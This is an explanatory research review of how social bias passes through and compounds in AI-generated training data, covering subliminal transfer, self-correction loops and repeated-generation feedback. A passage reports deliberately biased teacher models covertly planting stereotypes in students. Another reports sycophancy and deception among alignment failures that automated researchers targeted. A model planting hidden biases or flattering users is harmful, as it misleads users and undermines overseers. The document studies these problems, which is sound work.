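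The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student share a base model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is probably because the numbers carry traces of the teacher's internal workings rather than a coded message about cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found evidence that the data reflect where and how a bias was applied inside the teacher, down to individual activations, the values a network calculates as it processes text. A student built from the same model shares this internal structure, so learning to imitate the numbers can shift it toward the same bias. The traces may not have this effect on a student with a different structure.

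Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model. It also depended on how many parameters LoRA added and on the prompt. One Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the researchers used the same system prompt (the general instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when they left that prompt out of the test. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work by Feng, who found the effect at every size of LoRA after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. Feng's result makes the effect look less fragile, but doesn't show that it survives full fine-tuning.

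Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences for things like animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also pass between models that process images, and that the effect grows with the amount of training data. A preference is simpler than a social stereotype, though, so these results don't show that stereotypes spread this way.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on social bias. It found that a deliberately biased teacher model could pass a stereotype to a student model through text that never mentioned the group. The effect was strong when both models came from the same family, weaker or even reversed when they came from different families, and absent when the text consisted of mathematics problems. When the researchers hadn't made the teacher biased, the student's bias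 score fell or barely changed. This kind of transfer is therefore a real concern if someone has tampered with the generator, but there is little sign so far that ordinary generators spread stereotypes this way.

The synthetic data used by Li and colleagues were openly about people, jobs and cultures, so the text itself could carry the bias. Their results can therefore be explained without subliminal learning, although the conditions for it were partly met because they used LoRA and the same model as generator and target.

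Using a generator from a different model family can reduce the risk of hidden transfer, but it does much less about stereotypes in the text itself, which any model can learn. The different generator may well have similar stereotypes. All four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested, from companies in the United States, China and France, showed far too many Hispanic housekeepers and too few Black workers.

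## Models that criticise, revise and filter their own training data

A developer can use a language model to check a draft for stereotypes, rewrite it and discard what it can't repair, a process called self-correction. Self-correction at answer time changes only the text that one user receives, so the model will write the same kind of draft for the next user. Training the model on the corrected text changes the model itself.

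Let $x$ be the request, $y_0$ the draft, $c$ the criticism and $y_1$ the revision, and let $\pi$ stand for the model's probabilities:

$$\text{Answer time: } y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c) \qquad \text{Training: minimise } -\log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

A model that revises its answers as it responds needs the draft and the criticism to produce the better text. Training on the revised text teaches it to produce that text from the request alone, so it no longer has to criticise every answer. Revision that works at answer time may not work as well in training, where *Debias It Yourself* found less consistent improvement.

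### One letter through the loop

Suppose someone asks for a reference letter for Maria, a chemist who led a team of four, cut testing time by a third and is considerate to her colleagues.

1. The model drafts a letter that calls Maria a warm and caring colleague who helped to speed up testing.
2. The developer supplies a written principle: describe candidates by what they have done, in the words you would use for anyone. The model's criticism is that the letter puts kindness first, turns leading into helping and leaves out the team.
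3. The model revises the letter to: "Maria led a team of four and cut our testing time by a third. She is also considerate to her colleagues."
4. A filter checks that the letter includes all three facts, adds no others and still calls Maria "she". It discards letters that fail.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the original request followed by the revised letter, leaving out the principle and the criticism.

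A critic that reads one letter at a time can easily miss a stereotype, because a letter that praises a woman's warmth may be accurate. The stereotype is in the difference between letters for women and letters for men with the same record. A better check would have the model rewrite the letter for "Mark", with identical facts, and compare the two.

The filter can also unbalance the data. If it rejects 30% of 1,000 letters about women and 10% of 1,000 letters about men, 700 letters about women and 900 about men remain, so the cleaned dataset has a representation bias that the original lacked.

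### How the method developed

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to train chat models. The model answered harmful requests, such as one about hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised and revised its answers. The researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random for each revision and could repeat the cycle several times. The model sometimes wrote a criticism instead of a revision, which is one practical reason to filter the results.

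The revised answers became training data. In a second stage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the model wrote two answers to each request and an AI evaluator picked the better one. The model was then trained further on those choices instead of human judgements. Many of the principles dealt with harm in general and others with specific areas, so the method was not aimed at social bias alone.

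Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, looked at bias directly, but only at answer time. They tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The researchers asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to avoid bias, and then with the instruction and a request to reason first about how to follow it. They used three tests:

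- **BBQ.** On this test's unanswerable questions, the bias score measures how far the model's guesses follow stereotypes. For the largest model, the instruction lowered the score by about 43%, and adding the reasoning lowered it by about 84%.
- **Winogender.** The model chooses a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. Without the instruction, the probability of a female pronoun was moderately correlated with the share of women in the occupation. With the instruction and reasoning, the largest model's correlation fell to about zero.
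- **Law school admissions.** The model decides whether to admit a student to a course, and the researchers change only the student's race. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than White ones when asked plainly, but 7 points more likely with the instruction and reasoning.

The instructions began to work at 22 billion parameters. Winogender is better evidence for this threshold than BBQ, where smaller models scored close to zero without any instruction and so had little bias to remove. On Winogender, the correlation without the instruction was similar at every size, but the instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold.

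The overcorrection in the admissions result depended on how much RLHF the model had received. With the instruction alone, the largest model favoured White students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated Black and White students equally at about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues point out that favouring a disadvantaged group may be desirable in some settings, if the law allows it. But they also suggest fine-tuning models on answers produced with such instructions, and doing that with the admissions answers would train the preference into the model.

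### Can a model recognise its own stereotypes?

The argument for the loop is that recognising a stereotype is easier than avoiding one. A model drafts each word based on what it has already written, while a critic can read the whole text and check it for a specific problem. Ganguli and colleagues add that training text contains stereotypes but also, perhaps less often, examples of people identifying and correcting them.

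An example in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) supports the use of models to criticise their own output, but also shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that a model can overlook bias in an answer it has just given. In a test question, a Hindu and a Mormon are touring a farm, and the model must say which of them was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu, citing animal sacrifice in some Hindu traditions. When it judged this answer within the same conversation, it gave full marks for logic, completeness and objectivity. A separate copy, which was given the answer without the conversation, scored it zero on all three and criticised the cultural stereotype.

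So the model could identify the stereotype, but not straight after writing it. If a developer had filtered the data using the model's first judgement, the stereotyped answer would have entered the training data.

The researchers tested this on 2,118 BBQ questions whose correct answer is always "unknown". Each model wrote an answer with its reasoning, a critic scored it, and the model revised it up to three times, stopping early if the critic gave full marks. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns show results with a critic in a separate conversation.

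| Model that answers | Draft | Criticism in the same conversation | GPT-3.5 as critic | GPT-4o-mini as critic | Llama 3 70B as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 86.2 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.9 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 |

All three models improved when they criticised their own answers, and improved more when a separate copy of the model did so. The quality of the critic mattered most for GPT-3.5, the most biased of the three, whose accuracy doubled with Llama 3 as critic. According to Anantaprayoon and colleagues, a biased critic can amplify the bias of a better model. Their figures support this only when the criticised answers are compared with answers given without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.3% without reasoning and 80.6% with GPT-3.5 as critic, but that criticism still improved GPT-4o-mini's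 drafts.

Self-criticism did not always outperform a simpler prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% when told to avoid stereotypes and answer without reasoning, slightly better than when it criticised itself. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 65.3%, compared with 52.7% for self-criticism.

These questions also favour a cautious critic, because "unknown" is always the correct answer. A critic that objected to every other answer would score perfectly without recognising any stereotypes.

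#### Worse results with ordinary prompts

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much worse results from self-correction in *Self-Debias*. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to revise their own answers on six fairness tests and two reasoning tests. The average score fell for all four, by between 6.5 and 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77.5 to 64.0, mostly because it scored lower on tests with definite answers about people's incomes, credit and toxic comments.

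The questions may explain part of the disagreement. On UnQover, whose questions also lack the facts needed to answer them, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.5 to 57.8 when it revised its answers, but it mostly got worse on tests with definite answers. We would expect this if the request to revise mainly made the model more reluctant to commit to an answer, although two of the other three models got slightly worse on UnQover too. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also gave their critics explicit criteria and worked examples, and two of their models were much less biased to begin with.

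In another experiment, Feng and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the idea that a chief executive needs to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. In 11.8 to 32.6% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which the researchers take as a sign that they had detected the problem. The true rate of detection may be lower, because "but" can introduce any kind of thought. Even when they wrote such a word, the models usually reached the biased conclusion.

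#### Is the correction superficial?

Some researchers doubt that a model recognises bias in its answer when it corrects itself. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) examined hidden states, the values inside a network as it processes text. If a model understood that its answer was biased, those values should become less similar to biased content when it changed the answer. The paper found little sign of this and concluded that the instruction merely steers the model towards a better answer. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this view and examines why such a superficial process works as well as it does. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models also make poor use of outside criticism. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's large gains on BBQ when it had better critics.

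Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN Debias*, found a specific internal mechanism by comparing how parts of a model responded when it gave a biased answer and when it didn't. Less than 2% of the parameters clearly separated the two. Switching these off in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on unanswerable BBQ questions from 70.9% to 4.7%, while switching off a random selection of similar parts reduced it only to 63.0%.

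The two findings are compatible. The right answer to every one of those questions was "can't answer", so the parts that Zhang and colleagues found may control whether the model declines to guess. A model could decline more often without changing how it represents the stereotype.

If self-correction is superficial, that is a reason to train the model on its corrected responses, since an instruction works only while it is in the prompt. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* itself suggests that fine-tuning could strengthen the ability to self-correct.

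### Training on corrected answers

Feng and colleagues went on to train Qwen3-8B to correct itself. They took 10,000 BBQ questions, had GPT-4o write fair answers with reasoning, and collected biased answers from Qwen3-8B. The first stage of training combined two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, y^-, t)$$

Here $y^+$ is the fair answer, $y^-$ the biased one and $t$ an instruction to remove bias. The first term trains the model to give a fair answer immediately, and the second trains it to turn a biased answer into a fair one. In the next stage, the model learned to prefer a fair continuation over a biased one when both followed the same opening steps.

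The model then began to supply its own corrections. It revised biased answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions, three times per answer. The researchers kept the final revision if the last three versions reached the same conclusion, and trained the model to prefer it to the first answer. They carried out this process twice.

The table gives the average over the six fairness tests, calculated from the scores in the paper. The second column shows the results when the researchers asked the model to revise its answers.

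| Training of Qwen3-8B | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 57.7 |
| Fair answers only | 75.2 | 33.7 |
| Fair answers and corrections | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| The same, with preferences between continuations | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| The same, with two rounds of its own revisions | 78.8 | 79.1 |

The answers that GPT-4o wrote account for about 2.8 of the 4 points gained on first answers, and the model's own revisions account for about 1.1. The experiment therefore supports learning from a stronger model more than it supports self-correction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly reports that many of the apparent benefits of AI feedback may come from using a critic much stronger than the model being trained.

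Keeping the biased drafts in the training data helped. A model trained only on the fair answers hardly improved on the original, and its scores fell sharply when it had to revise. The usual loop discards each draft after revising it, but this result suggests that developers should consider training on both the draft and the revision.

The gains were small on average, but larger on the kind of question used in training. On 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions, errors fell from 89 to 26. About 29% of the errors before training and 23% of those after it involved stereotyped reasoning, so the number of clearly stereotyped errors fell from roughly 26 to 6.

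Feng and colleagues report similar gains for Llama 3.1 8B, but these figures are doubtful. After the first stage, Llama's scores match Qwen's to the decimal on seven of the eight tests, which is very unlikely for two different models.

Skill at multiple-choice bias questions may not carry over to writing. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on BBQ lowered fairness in open-ended tests by 1.4 to 4.5% across their three models. Updating only the few parts of each model linked to unbiased answers avoided this. Their training answers came from the benchmark rather than from the models' own revisions. Still, a developer who wants fairer reference letters should probably have the model correct letters rather than multiple-choice answers.

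The choice of principles may matter too. Huang, Liao and Siddarth (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on principles gathered from members of the public and another on principles written by a developer. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, also compared two sets of principles and found little difference on benchmarks, although one model emphasised non-discrimination more in its writing. Both studies compared one set of principles with another, so they can't show how much the training itself reduced bias.

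### What a filter lets through and what it removes

Feng and colleagues' filter improved the results, and without it the model got worse with each round. But the filter tests whether the revisions agree with each other, not whether they are fair. A stereotyped answer, such as that the Hindu wanted the animal, passes if the model reaches it three times in a row. The filter in Context-CDA removes sentences that leave the target model uncertain, so it would also keep a stereotype that the model is confident about.

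A critic may also prefer its own style. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses an AI judge's score as

$$R_{\text{AI}}(x) = R^*(x) + \delta(x)$$

where $R^*$ is the true quality of a text and $\delta$ a fixed taste, for instance for long or confident answers. Human judges are less consistent, but many of their errors point in different directions and cancel out. A fixed taste never cancels out, and training strengthens it because the model can't distinguish it from quality.

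If the critic prefers longer reference letters for everyone, the letters become longer but no less fair. The preference becomes a social bias when it depends on the group, for example when the critic rates letters about women as incomplete unless they mention kindness. This argument follows from how the training works, but the survey's examples are verbosity and confidence, not stereotypes.

#### Losing the group along with the stereotype

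The easiest way for a model to avoid stereotyping women is not to mention them, and this is largely how the 175-billion-parameter model in the study by Ganguli and colleagues removed the link between gender and occupation. It mostly wrote "they", although nobody had told it to use neutral pronouns, and when it did choose a gendered pronoun, it picked "he" or "she" about equally often. That may be fine for a single answer, but as training data, such text would not help fill a gap in biographies of women surgeons, because none of the surgeons would be identifiably women.

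*Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests that avoiding a group can also make a model less able to recognise bias. The researchers had models match the words "black" and "white" with negative words. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time. A base model chose "black" 64.1% of the time and the aligned version 91.4%, even though alignment had reduced openly racist answers. When the prompts used names associated with race, the figure for aligned models was only 38.5%.

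According to the researchers, the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless something made race explicit, so its training against racism had no effect. If so, some of the 91.4% may reflect associations with the colour black rather than with Black people. The study also concerned alignment training in general, not training on self-corrected text. Still, it is a reason to check that a filter doesn't remove examples that mention race fairly along with the biased ones.

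Excessive criticism can also make good text worse. When Feng and colleagues told their trained model that its previous answer was biased, whether it was or not, its average score across all eight tests fell from 81.7 to 80.4. Adding an external filter called BiasFilter lowered the average to 78.6, with the largest fall, from 67.1 to 54.5, on questions about people's incomes. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing valid context.

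#### Human checks

People can catch some of these errors, depending on which examples they see. *BiasFilter* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs fairer replies with more biased ones. The researchers had several models reply to 3,000 prompts about religion, gender, age and race, then used automatic scores to pick the most and least biased reply to each. GPT-4 scored these replies again, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Human annotators then checked the remaining pairs. This left 2,301 pairs in which the model continues a text and 1,894 in which it takes part in a conversation.

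People reviewed the pairs only after the models had filtered them, so they could reject pairs the models had misjudged but never saw stereotypes the models had missed. The 15-point rule also favours blatant cases over subtle ones, such as a letter that says a woman "helped" with work she led. People could find what the filter misses by reading a random sample of the text before any filtering.

### AI agents that design the training

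*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 chose how to train small open models to reduce ten measurable problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from using a stronger model's answers or any of the test data.

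Social bias was one of the ten, and the agents tried to reduce it in Olmo-3-7B. The tests, which included reference letters and professional biographies, measured whether the model described men and women as equally active and capable, and whether its portrayals of people changed with race. The highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw, which used scenes about two people in various occupations. With the method selected for further tests, Olmo's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 5 points, though this was within the margin of error.

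It is less clear that generated training data caused the improvement. Across all ten problems, 74% of the proposed methods used the target model's own output, and 56% filtered examples with a rule or by checking whether several answers agreed. But the paper doesn't describe the winning method for social bias. The methods for that problem typically used only about 300 examples, and those with more examples did no better.

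Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the data from the effect of the training method only for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. They measured each approach by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
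| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data, including the model's own output | 4.5% |
| The same, with an added term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Letting the agents generate data made no difference with ordinary fine-tuning, the last step of the basic loop. It seemed to help only when they could also change what the training rewarded. Each row is a single run on one 2-billion-parameter model, and sycophancy may respond differently from social bias. Even so, a developer who gets poor results from self-corrected letters should try a different training objective before generating more of them.

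## What happens over repeated rounds of training on generated data

Some of the text that models generate ends up in the training data of later models, so a small skew can compound. Suppose that each model writes about women surgeons 10% less often than they appear in its training data. If the first model trains on real biographies, in which women are 14.6% of surgeons, then 13.1% of the surgeons it writes about are women. If each later model trains only on the previous model's output, the figure falls to 11.8% for the second model and 8.6% for the fifth.

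Developers can start each round of training from the same base model or from the previous round's model. In the first case, only the generated data carry the skew forward. In the second, the model's parameters carry it too, so earlier rounds still influence the model even after the developer deletes their data.

Most research on repeated training on generated data concerns model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the rare cases in the original data and produce output that resembles that data less and less. Each model misses or distorts some of what it should have learned, and the next model is trained on output that contains those errors.

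### Fairness collapse

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* examines whether bias grows before a model visibly breaks down. The researchers took 27,752 real biographies from Bias in Bios, with equal numbers from each of the 28 professions but no attempt to balance men and women. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on these biographies. Then they had it write new ones and trained on those, for five rounds, with two ways of generating the text:

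- **Seeded generation.** The model receives the first 30 tokens of a real biography and writes the rest, so about half of the text is synthetic.
- **Few-shot generation.** The model sees three real biographies from a profession and writes a new one.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. The researchers combined the Equal Opportunity gaps for the 28 professions into one overall gap, where TPR is the true positive rate and $c$ a profession:

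$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_c \big(\text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

The table gives this gap in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on real biographies, and the top row shows the gap when the researchers kept training it on the same real text.

| Training data | Each round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
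| Real only | Continues | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
| Seeded | Continues | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Seeded | Restarts | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot | Continues | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Few-shot | Restarts | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap was above its starting level after every round of training on synthetic data, and much of the increase came in the first round. It never rose above that level with real data, so the likely cause is the generated text rather than the extra training.

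With seeded generation and continued training, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text. The fall therefore shows that the model's output became easier to predict, not that the model got better at predicting human writing. A developer who watched only perplexity would think the model was improving.

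Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the same five rounds. It fell to 34.6% with real biographies alone, so much of this loss probably came from repeated training on a narrow kind of text. The gap was an earlier sign of decline, because it had already widened after the first round, when the MMLU score had hardly changed.

The average doesn't show how much the professions differed. In the same seeded run, the gap for attorneys grew from 20 to 49 points in men's favour, and the gap for nurses from 9 to 43 points in women's favour. The gap for surgeons shrank from 4 points to almost nothing. The gaps for some professions also swung back and forth between rounds, so small changes in the average may be noise.

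Few-shot generation with continued training is an apparent exception. The gap fell from a peak of 18.82 to 13.45, but by then the model was breaking down. Its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its MMLU score to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Restarting each round prevented most of this damage but left a wider gap of 18.90.

Results on other measures of bias were mixed. In the seeded run with continued training, the preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but had fallen to 55.6% by the end. SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on the gender it mentions, rose every round, from 0.51 to 1.02.

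This was a very small model, and larger ones may behave differently. More importantly, the researchers did not generate any data to counter the bias. The few-shot prompt named a profession but no gender, and the seeded prompts inherited whatever gender the opening words suggested. Li and colleagues also used a neutral prompt in their repeated-round test. Bias built up in both experiments, which shows what can happen when nobody controls the generator's defaults.

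### When feedback stays stable

Bias doesn't have to grow in every round. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a model that labels photographs. Some people post its labels online, and the developer later collects them as training data, along with new labels written by people.

Suppose a dataset has 300 hospital photographs of women, 200 of nurses and 100 of doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. The most accurate strategy is to label every new picture "nurse". If the developer adds 300 pictures labelled this way, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83% (500 of 600). A model that labels a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" makes more mistakes but keeps the share at 67%.

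The second model behaves as if it were drawing samples from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this kind of behaviour limits how far bias can grow. Let $\delta$ be the most that a model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data, and suppose that each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model. If the excess bias settles at $b$, the model-labelled examples pass on $\frac{k}{m+k}\,b$ of it through the training data, and the next model adds at most $\delta$. So in the worst case

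$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}\,b + \delta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The bias can grow to at most $2\delta$ if people label half of the new examples, and to at most $5\delta$ if they label a fifth. If they label none, there is no limit. The theorem also assumes that $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Three experiments broadly fit this account.

- **Dogs.** A classifier trained on pictures of which half were dogs reproduced that share closely. After 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 points. With 50%, it had risen by 0.3.
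- **Men and women.** In pictures of activities such as cooking, where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds this reached 97% with 80% model-made labels and 95% with half. Activities dominated by men became more male at the same time.
- **Text.** GPT-2 completed sentences, either by drawing each word at random from the likelier options or by searching for the most probable continuation. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search.

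In the second experiment, $\delta$ was about 20 points. Even when people supplied half the labels, the theorem's upper bound on the share of women was 110%, so it guaranteed nothing. Real labels can't do much to limit bias in a loop whose model exaggerates strongly from the start.

Many text generators exaggerate in this way. Van der Linden and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender, which is closer to always choosing "nurse" than to sampling from the workforce. Greater randomness may help, but it isn't enough, since the gap still widened in the fairness collapse experiments, which used a fairly high temperature of 0.9. The theorem may also be too optimistic for generated biographies, because it assumes that the photographs remain real and only the labels come from a model.

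Making a model behave more like a sampler can make it worse at predicting new text. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. With the search method, the final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599.

Stability is also a modest goal, because even a perfect sampler preserves the original bias instead of reducing it.

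### Keeping real data in the mix

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that theoretical work has shown repeated training stays stable when a sufficient share of the data is real. The degree of stability depends on how developers combine real and generated data. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, describe three designs. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the output drifts further from the real data each round. If every round also includes the original real dataset, quality can stop declining, but at a lower level than the first model's. Adding fresh real data in each round can prevent the decline.

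In their simplest experiment, the amount of synthetic data affected how far models drifted from the real distribution, even though every model trained on the same 1,000 real points. Each model also trained on synthetic points from the model before it. After 100 generations, models trained with 125 synthetic points were 1.7 times as far from the real distribution as the first model. With 1,000 synthetic points, they were 6.7 times as far.

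Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that developers can also limit the decline by adding each round's synthetic data to the data from all earlier rounds instead of replacing the earlier data. According to Alemohammad and colleagues' summary of the result, this works without new real data in each round, as long as the dataset grows steadily.

Alemohammad and colleagues propose using a model's own output as a warning of where it is heading. They train a second copy of an image generator on that output, then steer generation away from the copy:

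$$s = (1+\omega)\,s_{\text{real}} - \omega\, s_{\text{synthetic}}$$

Here $s_{\text{real}}$ and $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ are the directions in which the original and the copy would adjust a noisy picture, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. In the simple experiment, the steering prevented any decline with 125 synthetic points. With 1,000 points, it reduced the final distance from 6.7 times the first model's to 1.2 times. The method can reportedly also shift a generator's output towards a chosen mix of groups, which would let a designer correct an imbalance rather than preserve it.

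Adding real data may help less with text than with images. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained language models on logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. The results may differ from those for images because of how much fresh data each loop received, since a small supply can't replace everything lost in each round.

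Preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own versions of US political news and leaned further to the right with each cycle. The researchers tried three remedies, including accumulating data, but none stopped the growing slant, even when collapse was under control. The experiment tested an old model for political bias rather than stereotyping, but it is a reason to measure bias separately from quality.

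The model itself can also make fresh data less representative. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that if a model keeps serving a group badly, fewer queries from that group reach the next training set. A company that relies on its users for real data could then lose the examples it most needs, while the total amount of real data looks sufficient.

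### Selecting the output each round

People usually publish only the generated pictures they like, and developers filter generated text before training on it. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that repeated retraining on selected output optimises for the preferences of whoever selects it, which could correct a stereotype or strengthen it depending on those preferences.

Take biographies of women surgeons, half of which emphasise kindness and half technical skill. If a reviewer keeps 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second, 60% of the remaining biographies emphasise kindness. Let $p_t$ be that share after round $t$. If the next model reproduces the share and the reviewer applies the same taste again,

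$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{0.9}{0.6}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The odds that a biography emphasises kindness grow by half in every round, and after five rounds 88% of the biographies do so. A reviewer with the opposite taste would reduce the share to 12%. The process doesn't stop at a balanced portrayal in either case, for the same reason that training only on anti-stereotyped sentences can overshoot.

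Real data limit the effect. If half of each round's training set is real biographies with an even split, the share that emphasises kindness levels off at about 59%. A developer could also stop selecting when the text reaches the desired balance, or set a fixed quota for each kind.

### Quotas in every generation

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested quotas over as many as 40 generations. They drew on algorithmic reparation, which Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed in 2021 as a way to use machine learning to redress past discrimination. This can include deliberately directing more benefits to marginalised groups or withdrawing a system altogether. Wyllie and colleagues simulated one small part of the approach by making each training batch representative.

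1. Draw a pool of examples 25% larger than the batch (33% for one of the datasets).
2. Use classifiers to label each example's group and outcome.
3. Give every group-label cell an equal quota, and fill each quota as far as the pool allows.
4. Fill any remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.

Suppose a batch has 100 places and the pool of 125 contains 60, 35, 20 and 10 examples from four cells. The quotas are 25 each, so the method takes 25, 25, 20 and 10, then fills the last 20 places mostly from the largest cell. The batch ends up with about 41, 29, 20 and 10 examples, compared with 48, 28, 16 and 8 without quotas. One batch changes only a little, but the next generation can start from slightly more balanced data. The method only selects among existing examples, so it can't fill a cell that the generator has stopped producing.

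The researchers used four image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits or house numbers, coloured to create an artificial minority group. The task for these is to tell whether a digit is below five. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether annotators had labelled a person attractive, with groups defined by gender. In FairFace, the task is to predict gender, with groups defined by race and age.

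#### Chains of classifiers

In the first set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. Without quotas, accuracy on the two datasets of digits fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations. On the house-number dataset, the gaps in positive predictions and in equalized odds each widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Quotas significantly narrowed both gaps on the digit datasets and CelebA, and reduced the loss of performance. But on the handwritten digits, the equalized-odds gap began to grow again after about 15 generations, while the gap in positive predictions kept shrinking. The test labels came from the original, deliberately skewed data, so a classifier that moved towards equal quotas disagreed with those labels more often. Whether the growing gap was a failure depends on whether the labels were right.

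The quotas did not improve overall fairness on FairFace. They increased the number of young white people who were not labelled male, but the original generator rarely produced convincing faces from the other six racial categories, so the pool contained too few of them to select from.

Wyllie and colleagues also show how easily a developer could miss the decline. When they tested each classifier against the labels from its predecessor, it appeared almost perfectly accurate, with no equalized-odds gap. The problem was visible only when they tested against the original labels.

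#### Chains of generators

In the second set, each image generator trained on the previous one's pictures, and a new classifier trained on the results. The damage happened much faster. Generated pictures stopped being useful for training after about 15 generations for handwritten digits, 5 for house numbers, and 1 to 5 for faces. In CelebA, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures.

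Applying quotas while training the generator preserved the balance of groups and outcomes better on all four datasets than applying them while training the classifier. It also made the classifiers fairer but somewhat less accurate on handwritten digits and CelebA. However, it could not produce equal representation in CelebA, and large disparities between races remained on FairFace. On the house numbers, the classifiers had wider fairness gaps than when quotas were applied during classifier training, even though the pictures were better balanced.

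If the method picks the same rare examples more often than common ones, those examples go through more rounds of copying and labelling, and errors can build up in them faster. Including more pictures of a group in the batch doesn't improve the quality of those pictures.

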